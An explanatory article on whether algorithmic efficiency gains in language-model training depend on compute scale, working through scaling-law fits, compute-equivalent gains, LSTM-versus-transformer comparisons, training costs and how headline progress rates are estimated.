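# Do algorithmic efficiency gains in AI depend on scale, and what do small training budgets gain from them?

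## Training compute, scaling laws and the question of small budgets

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is any change that lets developers train a model to the same performance with less computation. It includes new network designs, better training procedures, and better ways of splitting a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Many estimates also include better data. The usual estimate is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. Many forecasters apply that rate to training runs of every size, but recent experiments suggest that better algorithms have helped small runs much less than large ones.

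### Counting training compute

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the next token slightly better. Almost all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point format, a computer's version of scientific notation. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

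A simple rule gives the total for a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting operations. To process one token, the network performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, or 4 FLOP. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

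C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The largest models in the same study had 1.5 billion parameters. On the study's standard schedule, a model trained for 250,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each step, which makes about 131 billion tokens. Six times 1.5 billion times 131 billion is about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

The rule is least reliable for very small models. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is minor as long as the network is wide compared with the length of the passages. They also excluded from N the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. That table is a small part of a large model, but it makes up most of the smallest transformers that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for *On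 the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose experiments raised the question of small budgets. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 32 numbers for each, the table holds 1.6 million parameters, nearly the entire model. Gundlach and colleagues measured FLOP with a profiler, a program that records the operations a computer actually performs.

### Loss and scaling laws

The standard way to compare the performance of language models is by their loss. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over text kept out of training. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss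 of 2 to about 14%.

No model can reach zero loss, because text is not fully predictable. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable continuations, and no amount of training will reveal which one a particular writer chose. The loss from this unpredictability is called the irreducible loss, and the rest of a model's loss is the reducible loss. Researchers can't observe the irreducible loss directly, so they infer it from the shape of the loss curve as models improve. Their estimates differ somewhat. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 1.9 for their web text and cite other fits between 1.68 and 2.01.

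A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as training compute, model size or data grows. For compute, the usual form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, E the irreducible loss, A a constant and α the scaling exponent, which sets how steeply the reducible loss falls. An example with round numbers comes from a law that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted in 2022 and that Gundlach and colleagues restate. In it E is 1.69 and α is about 0.154. A training run of 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP then has a reducible loss of 1.0 and a total loss of 2.69. With ten times the compute, the reducible loss is 0.70 and the total 2.39; with a hundred times, they are 0.49 and 2.18. Every tenfold increase multiplies the reducible loss by the same 0.70, so a plot of it against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, is a straight line. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

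That last figure is very sensitive to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their own small transformers, at which halving takes about 1,700 times the compute. The exponent also depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so the difference does not necessarily mean that their models were worse. The treatment of the floor matters too, since Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the total loss, without a floor, and found an exponent of only 0.050. Exponents are therefore hard to compare between studies, but comparisons within one study, on the same data, are much more informative. A new algorithm that lowers the constant A and leaves α unchanged saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, whereas if it raises α, the saving grows with the size of the run.

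Scaling laws have held across about eight orders of magnitude of compute in the work of Kaplan and colleagues, but they are patterns in data and are not guaranteed to continue. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), adds that a lower loss need not bring a proportionate gain in usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

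### LSTMs, transformers and compute-optimal training

Before 2017, the leading language models were recurrent networks, most commonly long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers as its memory, with learned gates that control what it keeps and discards. It can use information from several hundred tokens back only if that information has stayed in its memory through every step in between.

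The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has no running memory of this kind. At each position, it uses an operation called attention to draw directly on all the earlier tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. During training it can also process every position in a passage at the same time, which suits chips built to do many calculations in parallel.

Compute-optimal training means dividing a compute budget between model size and amount of data to minimize loss. Under the 6ND rule, a model with twice the parameters can train on only half the tokens for the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any increase in compute into larger models. In 2022, in work known as Chinchilla after the model they trained, DeepMind researchers concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and the common rule of thumb became 20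 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a budget of 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, while 10^22 FLOP is enough for about 9 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens.

### What a training budget buys

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money by dividing the FLOP by the number that one chip completes in an hour and multiplying the result by the chip's hourly rent. They use the Nvidia H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and assume that training runs achieve 15% to 35% of that peak and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $2.60 per 10^18 FLOP, give or take a factor of two. The table applies that price to every row except the last, which uses a cost estimate from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research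 institute that tracks AI development. The compute figures for the three named commercial models are also Epoch AI estimates.

| Training compute (FLOP) | A run of about that size | Rough cost at present prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | The smallest runs in the scaling fits of Gundlach and colleagues | 3 cents |
| 10^19 | A transformer of 13 million parameters on the standard schedule of Kaplan and colleagues | $26 |
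| 1.2 × 10^21 | The largest models of Kaplan and colleagues | $3,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | A notable model of 2023, on the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use | $34,000 |
| 1.0 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek, 2024) | $2.6 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | $55 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | $490 million |

A run of 10^19 FLOP would take a single H800 about half a day, and one of 10^22 FLOP would take 64 of them a little over a week. The final experiments of Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100s, a much older chip. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million chip-hours. Its cost works out at only about $1 per 10^18 FLOP, mainly because Epoch AI's estimates imply that xAI ran its chips much closer to their peak speed than Denain and Wu assume. The costs in the middle of the table may therefore be too high for a developer that uses its chips very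 efficiently.

They are also the costs of one successful run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 10% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. Most of the rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models the companies never released. A small developer that copies a published recipe can avoid much of this spending.

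Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Larger ones very probably exist, but developers often do not disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs of late 2026 would be well above 10^27 FLOP. A small budget is one far below the largest runs of its time, so what counts as small changes as those runs grow. DeepSeek-V2 used about a twentieth of the compute of GPT-4 and about a five-hundredth of that of Grok 4.

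### Does the threefold rate hold for small runs?

In a cautious version of the common claim, Bengio and colleagues write that studies of language models suggest efficiency improves about threefold a year, but are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Other estimates vary much more, and a newsletter from Epoch AI collects some that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. At three times a year, five years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 243. Epoch AI also finds that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, which over five years would cut the cost by a further factor of about seven. Together the two trends would reduce the cost of matching DeepSeek-V2 from $2.6 million to about $1,500. With cheaper chips but no algorithmic progress, it would still cost about $350,000. What a university group or a small company will be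 able to train in 2031 depends almost entirely on where the actual cost falls between those two figures.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are the main reason to doubt that algorithmic efficiency improves at the same rate for all training budgets. An earlier and widely used estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, those innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Adding published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, brought the total to less than 100. They attribute the gap to two of the largest advances, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the adoption of Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between model size and training data, which save proportionately more compute in larger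 training runs. If they are right, a run of 10^19 FLOP has received only part of the 22,000-fold gain, and some of the rapid progress that researchers have measured among leading models comes from the growth of those models' budgets.

An obvious weakness of this evidence is that any figure for 10^22 FLOP comes from extending a fitted line across nearly five orders of magnitude. By the 6ND rule, the largest transformer in these experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Better training data is also a rival explanation for much of the 22,000-fold gain. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, it accounts for a large part of the measured progress, and its benefit might reach small runs as fully as large ones. It is therefore still unclear whether the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year for a run of 10^19 or 10^22 FLOP, as it seems to for the largest runs.

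The answer matters for law as well as for small developers, because some laws and proposals set fixed limits in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that 33 publicly disclosed models had reached that level by about the middle of 2025. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, then in five years a developer could match a model trained at that limit with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost roughly $100,000 at present prices and be far below the threshold. If it falls by a factor of 1.5 each year, the same performance would still take more than 10^24 FLOP and cost over $3 million, so a fixed limit would keep covering most developers able to build such a model for several years longer.

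## Efficiency gain as one number and as a function of compute

Researchers usually express the benefit of a better algorithm as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is how many times more compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. Most published rates of algorithmic progress measure how fast this gain grows. If the gain is the same in training runs of every size, one number describes it fully. If it changes with size, "three times a year" can mean several different things, and the differences between them may be large for a developer with a small budget.

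### The gain as a single multiplier

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the term to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C without the improvement.
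2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach p* without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In their illustration, the improved model performs as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, so the gain is 5. The method assumes compute-optimal training throughout, because otherwise some of the measured gain might come from correcting a badly planned baseline.

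Often the available results give only a lower bound on the efficiency gain. Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold. The gain also depends heavily on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one technique for training models to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900-fold on instruction-following but none on many standard language tests. Comparing models by their loss avoids some of this difficulty, since every model faces the same task.

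A harder problem is that Davidson and colleagues calculated each of these multipliers at only one scale, the model size the original researchers had used. They noted that the multipliers might differ at other sizes, because some techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step, typically help large models more than small ones.

### Parallel shifts and steeper curves

Gundlach and colleagues replace the single multiplier with a function of compute, the CEG function f(C). An old algorithm with compute C performs as well as a new one with compute C / f(C). A CEG multiplier is the value of this function at one C. The function is constant for a scale-independent innovation and rises or falls with C for a scale-dependent one.

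On a logarithmic plot of reducible loss against compute, a new algorithm that lowers the constant A and leaves the exponent α alone has a line parallel to the old one, and the horizontal distance between them is the same everywhere. The gain is

f = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α)

and C does not appear in it. The lines are so nearly flat that a small vertical shift is a large horizontal one. With an exponent of 0.093, an innovation that cuts reducible loss by 10% at every budget is worth a factor of 3.1 in compute. With an exponent of 0.154, the same 10% is worth only a factor of 2.0.

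If the new algorithm has a larger exponent, its line is steeper and the horizontal distance between the lines grows with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same choice for test scores instead of loss. Its model sets capability equal to k × log(compute) + b, so progress can raise b, which lifts the whole line, or k, which makes it steeper. The main analysis allows only b to change. The dataset contained too few leading models at widely different budgets to show whether k also changed.

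*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress, makes a similar assumption. It models better algorithms as multiplying a developer's effective parameters and data by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year and is the same for runs of every size. The paper also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time. These predicted the performance of models left out of the fit about as well as the preferred version did, so the historical data do not clearly favour equal gains at every scale over gains that grow with scale. The assumption affects the results. When the paper modelled the transformer as a fixed proportional cut in loss, the transformer's estimated gain barely changed across a thousandfold increase in compute, from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25.

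Lines with different slopes must cross, and below the crossing point f is less than 1, so the newer algorithm is the worse choice. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that LSTMs and other older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, define a compute-dependent advance as one that may bring little benefit, or even do harm, at a baseline level of compute but brings large benefits at a higher one. They add that these benefits usually appear gradually and that researchers may well discover such an advance in small experiments.

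The gain can also be undefined. Suppose an LSTM's reducible loss never fell below 2.0, however much compute it used. A transformer that reached 1.8 would then have no LSTM equivalent. Calling the gain infinite would be of little use in a forecast. If the newer algorithm levelled off instead, it could save compute up to a certain level of performance and be useless beyond it.

### Deriving the gain from two power laws

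Gundlach and colleagues fitted the following curves to small models that they trained on the same web text:

- LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × K^(−0.093)

C is the LSTM's training compute and K the transformer's. To find the gain, set the two losses equal and solve for K:

K = (86.2 / 39.7)^(1/0.093) × C^(0.067/0.093)

Dividing C by K then gives

f(C) = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

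The power on C depends only on the ratio of the two exponents. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gain would be constant. With these values, every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by 1.9.

| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Transformer compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 2.47 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
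| 10^20 | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 93 |
| 10^22 | 1.33 | 3.0 × 10^19 | 340 |

Substituting the second row's numbers into the original curves confirms them. An LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP has a reducible loss of 39.7 × 0.0622 = 2.47, and a transformer trained with 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP has the same reducible loss, 86.2 × 0.0287 = 2.47. Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at 2.5. The rounded coefficients above give 6.8 and 25, so rounding alone can change these figures by about 15%.

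Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, and every gain above that level is an extrapolation. Small errors in the slopes become large errors in the gain when the lines are extended this far. Gundlach and colleagues held the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. Their estimate of the total gain from all the innovations they studied, at 2023 budgets, ranged from 485 to 35,860, around a central value of 3,360. Extended downwards, the lines cross at about 9 × 10^12 FLOP. That is a thousand times less compute than the smallest runs in the fit, so the crossing point doesn't reliably show where an LSTM would perform better.

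It also matters whose compute the gain refers to. The table starts from an LSTM's budget and finds how much less a transformer needs. Davidson and colleagues start from the improved model's budget and find how much more the old method would need, which gives a larger number whenever the gain grows with scale:

g(K) = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.067) × K^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 0.0000094 × K^0.39

A transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 9.1 × 10^19 FLOP, a gain of 91. The table's figure of 26 is instead the gain for matching an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP. At 10^22 FLOP, the two gains are about 3,200 and 340. Both are correct, but the larger applies to a developer who wants to know what a fixed budget can now achieve, and the smaller to someone who wants to reproduce an old LSTM's performance with less compute.

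It is not always clear whether a published gain is measured at the older algorithm's compute budget or the newer one's. Gundlach and colleagues report that the transformer and compute-optimal training together give a gain of about 1,300-fold over LSTMs at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Their curve for an early transformer design gives roughly 1,400-fold if that budget is the transformer's and 230-fold if it is the LSTM's, so the reported gain evidently refers to the transformer's budget, although their formal definition starts from the older algorithm's.

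Some steeper curves have smaller effects. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests a method in which a language model gains parameters partway through training. The method's fitted advantage over ordinary training is 1.6 times at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times at 1.23 × 10^21, with a projected 2.7 times at 10^25. This advantage grows by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 90% for the gap between the LSTM and the transformer. The researchers also trained a model of 7.4 billion parameters well beyond the range of their fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. The extrapolation worked over about one order of magnitude, which is encouraging but much easier than extrapolating over the five orders from 10^17 to 10^22.

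Gains of this form also appear outside language modelling. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a 1.39-fold improvement in the exponent for training compute, so the old system's compute must grow as the 1.39th power of the new system's to match its performance. The ratio of the transformer's exponent to the LSTM's happens to be the same.

### The same effect in ordinary algorithms

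Computer scientists have long known that a better algorithm can bring a larger improvement on larger problems. Checking every item in a list of n items takes n steps. If a better method takes log₂ n steps, the improvement is 2-fold for 4 items and 4-fold for 16. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, give the example of finding the nearest neighbour of a point in a dataset, where the improvement from better algorithms rises from 15-fold for 100 points to about 4 million-fold for 100 million.

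Sherry and Thompson drew on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms, each of which gives exact solutions to one kind of problem. They calculated an average yearly improvement for 110 of these families at three problem sizes and compared it with the improvement in computer hardware.

| Problem size n | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
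|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Over ten years, the median rates compound to factors of about 1.8, 4 and 12, so the same history of invention looks slow or fast depending on the size of the problem. Families also varied widely around these medians. Nearly half hardly improved at any size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year.

The comparison with AI training is helpful but loose, because a mathematical argument establishes how many steps an exact algorithm takes for inputs of any size, while no such argument supports a scaling exponent. Constants matter in both cases. The Coppersmith–Winograd method of 1990 multiplies very large matrices in fewer steps than its predecessors, but its constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation. They found this to be an exception. In the 65% of algorithm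 families where they could reconstruct the constants, including them barely changed the measured improvement for problems of size one million.

### Three yearly rates

If the efficiency gain varies with compute, "the rate of algorithmic progress" can refer to at least three quantities. The fixed-capability rate is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The fixed-budget rate is the yearly growth in the gain at a fixed compute budget. The frontier rate is the yearly growth in the gain across models whose compute budgets are also growing.

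In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. As an example, they say that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year. They note that a fuller account would also have to allow for scale-dependence.

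If the shifts are parallel, the three rates are identical, so a researcher could measure any one and use the result for the other two. Suppose that an innovation each year cuts reducible loss by 10% at every budget, and that the exponent stays at 0.093. The compute needed to reach any given loss then falls 3.1-fold a year. A developer with 10^18 FLOP sees a gain over the starting algorithm of 3.1 after one year and 9.6 after two. A developer whose budget has grown a hundredfold in that time sees the same gains, because they don't depend on the size of the budget.

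A single switch to a steeper curve breaks this agreement. In the table below, developers train LSTMs in year 0, switch to transformers in year 1, and then change nothing except the largest budget, which grows tenfold each year. The gains are relative to an LSTM and use the formula for g above.

| Year | Largest budget (FLOP) | Gain at the largest budget | Gain at a budget of 10^17 FLOP | Compute for a reducible loss of 1.5 (FLOP) |
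|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LSTM) | 10^17 | 1 | 1 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
| 1 (transformer) | 10^18 | 91 | 37 | 8.3 × 10^18 |
| 2 | 10^19 | 220 | 37 | 8.3 × 10^18 |
| 3 | 10^20 | 540 | 37 | 8.3 × 10^18 |
| 4 | 10^21 | 1,300 | 37 | 8.3 × 10^18 |

After year 1 the frontier rate is 2.4-fold a year, although nobody has invented a new algorithm. The gain at 10^17 FLOP stays at 37, and the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.5, or any other fixed level, does not fall. Someone looking only at the third column might conclude that researchers were making steady discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking the growing advantage of one algorithm for the invention of new ones.

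If the switch is counted, the average rates over the four years also differ: about 6-fold a year for the frontier rate, 3.8-fold for the fixed-capability rate and 2.5-fold for the fixed-budget rate. Each average spreads a single jump over the whole period, so none is a sound basis for predicting year 5.

The general relationship is simple when the gain is a power law in compute:

frontier rate = fixed-budget rate × G^s

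where G is the yearly growth in budgets and s is the power to which the gain rises with the budget. For parallel shifts s is zero, and the second factor is 1. For the transformer and the LSTM s is 0.39. On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, the budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year, so the frontier rate would be about 1.7-fold with no new algorithms. Their own figure for a similar series of models is about 1.6-fold. It would be zero growth if they measured the same models against an ordinary transformer, so the choice of reference algorithm matters too.

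The fixed-capability rate is the easiest of the three to observe. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it catch-up progress and notes that measuring it takes only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring progress at the frontier usually requires a counterfactual, such as how well a 2012 algorithm would have performed with a compute budget that nobody used for it at the time. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from small runs of the old algorithm, and the measured gain includes all the uncertainty of that extrapolation.

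Direct measurements are too noisy to separate the three rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses individual models to estimate progress both at fixed capability and at fixed budget. The compute needed for a given capability fell 2-fold to 400-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. At fixed budgets, capability rose 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on the study's own scale. These budgets ranged from about 10^23 to 10^26.5 FLOP, far above those of a small developer. Each estimate was based on ten models or fewer.

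### High capabilities and small budgets

The lower the target loss, the more the switch from LSTMs to transformers reduces the compute needed to reach it, because transformers' loss falls more steeply as compute grows. In this case, scale dependence makes the compute needed for advanced capabilities fall faster.

| Target reducible loss | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute (FLOP) | Reduction in cost |
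|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 25-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 210-fold |
| 1.0 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 1,100-fold |

A developer with 10^19 FLOP, or about $26 of computing at present prices, could already reach a loss of 2.5 with an LSTM. The 25-fold saving at that level lets the developer use less compute but doesn't put a lower loss within reach. The 210-fold saving at a loss of 1.5 makes that level reachable for the first time. The compute needed for a loss of 1.0 has fallen by a much larger factor, but it is still 65 times the developer's whole budget. The compute needed for a high capability can therefore fall rapidly without helping a small developer until it comes within that developer's budget.

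Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency, which correspond to these two views. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer do better with a given investment. They argue that large investors also benefit from the performance effect, and so tend to stay ahead and discover new capabilities first even as older ones spread. Their diagrams are conceptual and aren't meant to show actual slopes. If the curve shifts in parallel, every developer's effective compute budget grows by the same factor, so the ratio between large and small budgets stays the same. That ratio grows if the new curve is also steeper. For example, a transformer trained with 10^19 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 2.2 × 10^21, while one trained with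 10^22 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with 3.2 × 10^25. A thousandfold difference in actual compute therefore becomes a nearly 15,000-fold difference in LSTM-equivalent compute.

In absolute terms, though, the switch reduces loss slightly more for the small developer. Reducible loss falls from 2.12 to 1.47 at 10^19 FLOP and from 1.33 to 0.78 at 10^22. The proportional improvement is larger for the bigger budget, at 42% against 30%. The compute-equivalent gain magnifies the difference between the two budgets because each further reduction in an LSTM's loss takes much more compute than the last. Whether the small developer is worse off therefore depends on how loss translates into useful abilities, which a compute multiplier does not measure.

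## How headline rates of algorithmic progress are estimated

Published rates of algorithmic progress come from three main methods. Researchers retrain old and new designs to the same level of performance, fit a scaling law with a time trend to others' published results, or look for the model that reached each performance level with the least compute. Only the first method involves new experiments, and those were small.

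### Retraining to a fixed target

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated how much computation it took to train networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier whose success in 2012 drew wide attention to neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, most of which they trained themselves. They calculated each network's training computation by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it that the network needed to match AlexNet.

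EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, needed 4 passes through the training data where AlexNet had needed 90, and each pass took about half as many operations. Together, these reductions cut the compute 44-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months over seven years, growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient in the same period.

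By their counts, AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train and EfficientNet-b0 about 6 × 10^15. The result is a fixed-capability rate for very small runs, each of which would cost less than a dollar at present prices. It requires no extrapolation, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about scaling exponents. But it applies to only one target, and it is sensitive to training details. Adjusting how quickly the learning rate fell often changed the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet had also reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

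Some newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11, for example, needed 38% more, although it eventually became more accurate. Hernandez and Brown also shrank ResNet-50, a larger network, to a size better suited to the target, which by itself made it 2.1 times as efficient. So at small scale, part of the measured gain came from choosing a network of the right size.

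They had expected the rate of progress to depend heavily on the level of performance, so they also measured it at ResNet-50's higher accuracy. Efficiency doubled every 17 months, almost the same rate as at AlexNet's accuracy. But a full ResNet-50 run takes only about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, five times as much as AlexNet, so the two targets are too close together in compute to show much about the effect of scale.

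Their figures for machine translation cover larger runs. Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014, took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. The 2017 transformer matched it with 61 times less compute, a fifth of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The saving was only 9-fold against GNMT, a much more refined LSTM system from 2016 that took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Extending the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small language models gives savings of about 70-fold at Seq2Seq's budget and 100-fold at GNMT's. The 70-fold estimate is close to the measured 61, but the 100-fold estimate is far above the measured 9, so the quality of the LSTM seems to matter at least as much as the size of the run.

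Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and efficiency at AlexNet's level improved 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute in the largest runs, meaning the compute that 2012 methods would have needed for the same results, grew 7.5 million-fold. The multiplication is valid only if a gain measured in runs of 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP also applies to the largest runs. They called this part of their work speculative and thought 25-fold was probably too low, mainly because algorithms often save the most compute when a capability first appears. For example, scaling up an early game-playing program to AlphaGo's level might have taken over 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used.

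### Adding a time trend to a scaling law

Retraining old designs at modern scale would be extremely expensive. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results to separate the contributions of compute, data and algorithms. They estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 8 that includes the rate estimated from retraining.

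Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for more than 400 models on two sets of Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. For 231 of these they had the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. In simplified notation, their equation is

L = E + A / (N × e^(a × t))^α + B / (D × e^(b × t))^β

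where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants a and b are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The exponents α and β set how steeply loss falls with model size and with data.

Suppose a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, appears T years after the reference date. A model from the reference date would need N × e^(aT) parameters and D × e^(bT) tokens to match it. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the older model needs e^((a+b)T) times as much compute. This ratio doesn't depend on N or D, so the gain is the same for runs of every size.

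The growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, compute efficiency would double every 8. In the preferred fit, compute efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain per year, the source of the usual "threefold" rate. The interval corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold, which matches the twofold to sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues give.

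Ho and colleagues tried roughly 90 specifications. Those with changing exponents explained 88% to 91% of the variation in results left out of the fit, and the preferred one explained about 91%. A simple example suggests why they fit about equally well. If we consider only the last term of the equation, and a new algorithm raises β from 0.040 to 0.044 with B unchanged, a new model with D tokens matches an old one with D^1.1. The gain is therefore D^0.1, which is 6.3 for 100 million tokens and 12.6 for 100 billion. Assuming a constant gain of 8.9 would be wrong by a factor of 1.4 at each end, but at such low exponents this changes the predicted loss by only about 1.4%. An error that small would be hard to notice among results from some 200 papers that used different tokenizers and text processing.

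Ho and colleagues point out that better algorithms and larger budgets arrived together, so most of the evidence about new algorithms comes from large models and most of the evidence about old ones comes from small models. This makes it even harder to tell whether the gain depends on scale. Recent small runs and old large runs would show this, but very few old large runs exist.

The 22,000-fold total covers 2014 to 2023, because the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute dates from 2014. It combines the ten best-performing specifications, which have a median doubling time of 7.8 months. The preferred fit's doubling time of 8.4 months would give only 7,400-fold over the same nine years. Across that fit's interval, the total would range from about 190-fold to 17 million-fold, because moderate uncertainty in the yearly rate compounds over time.

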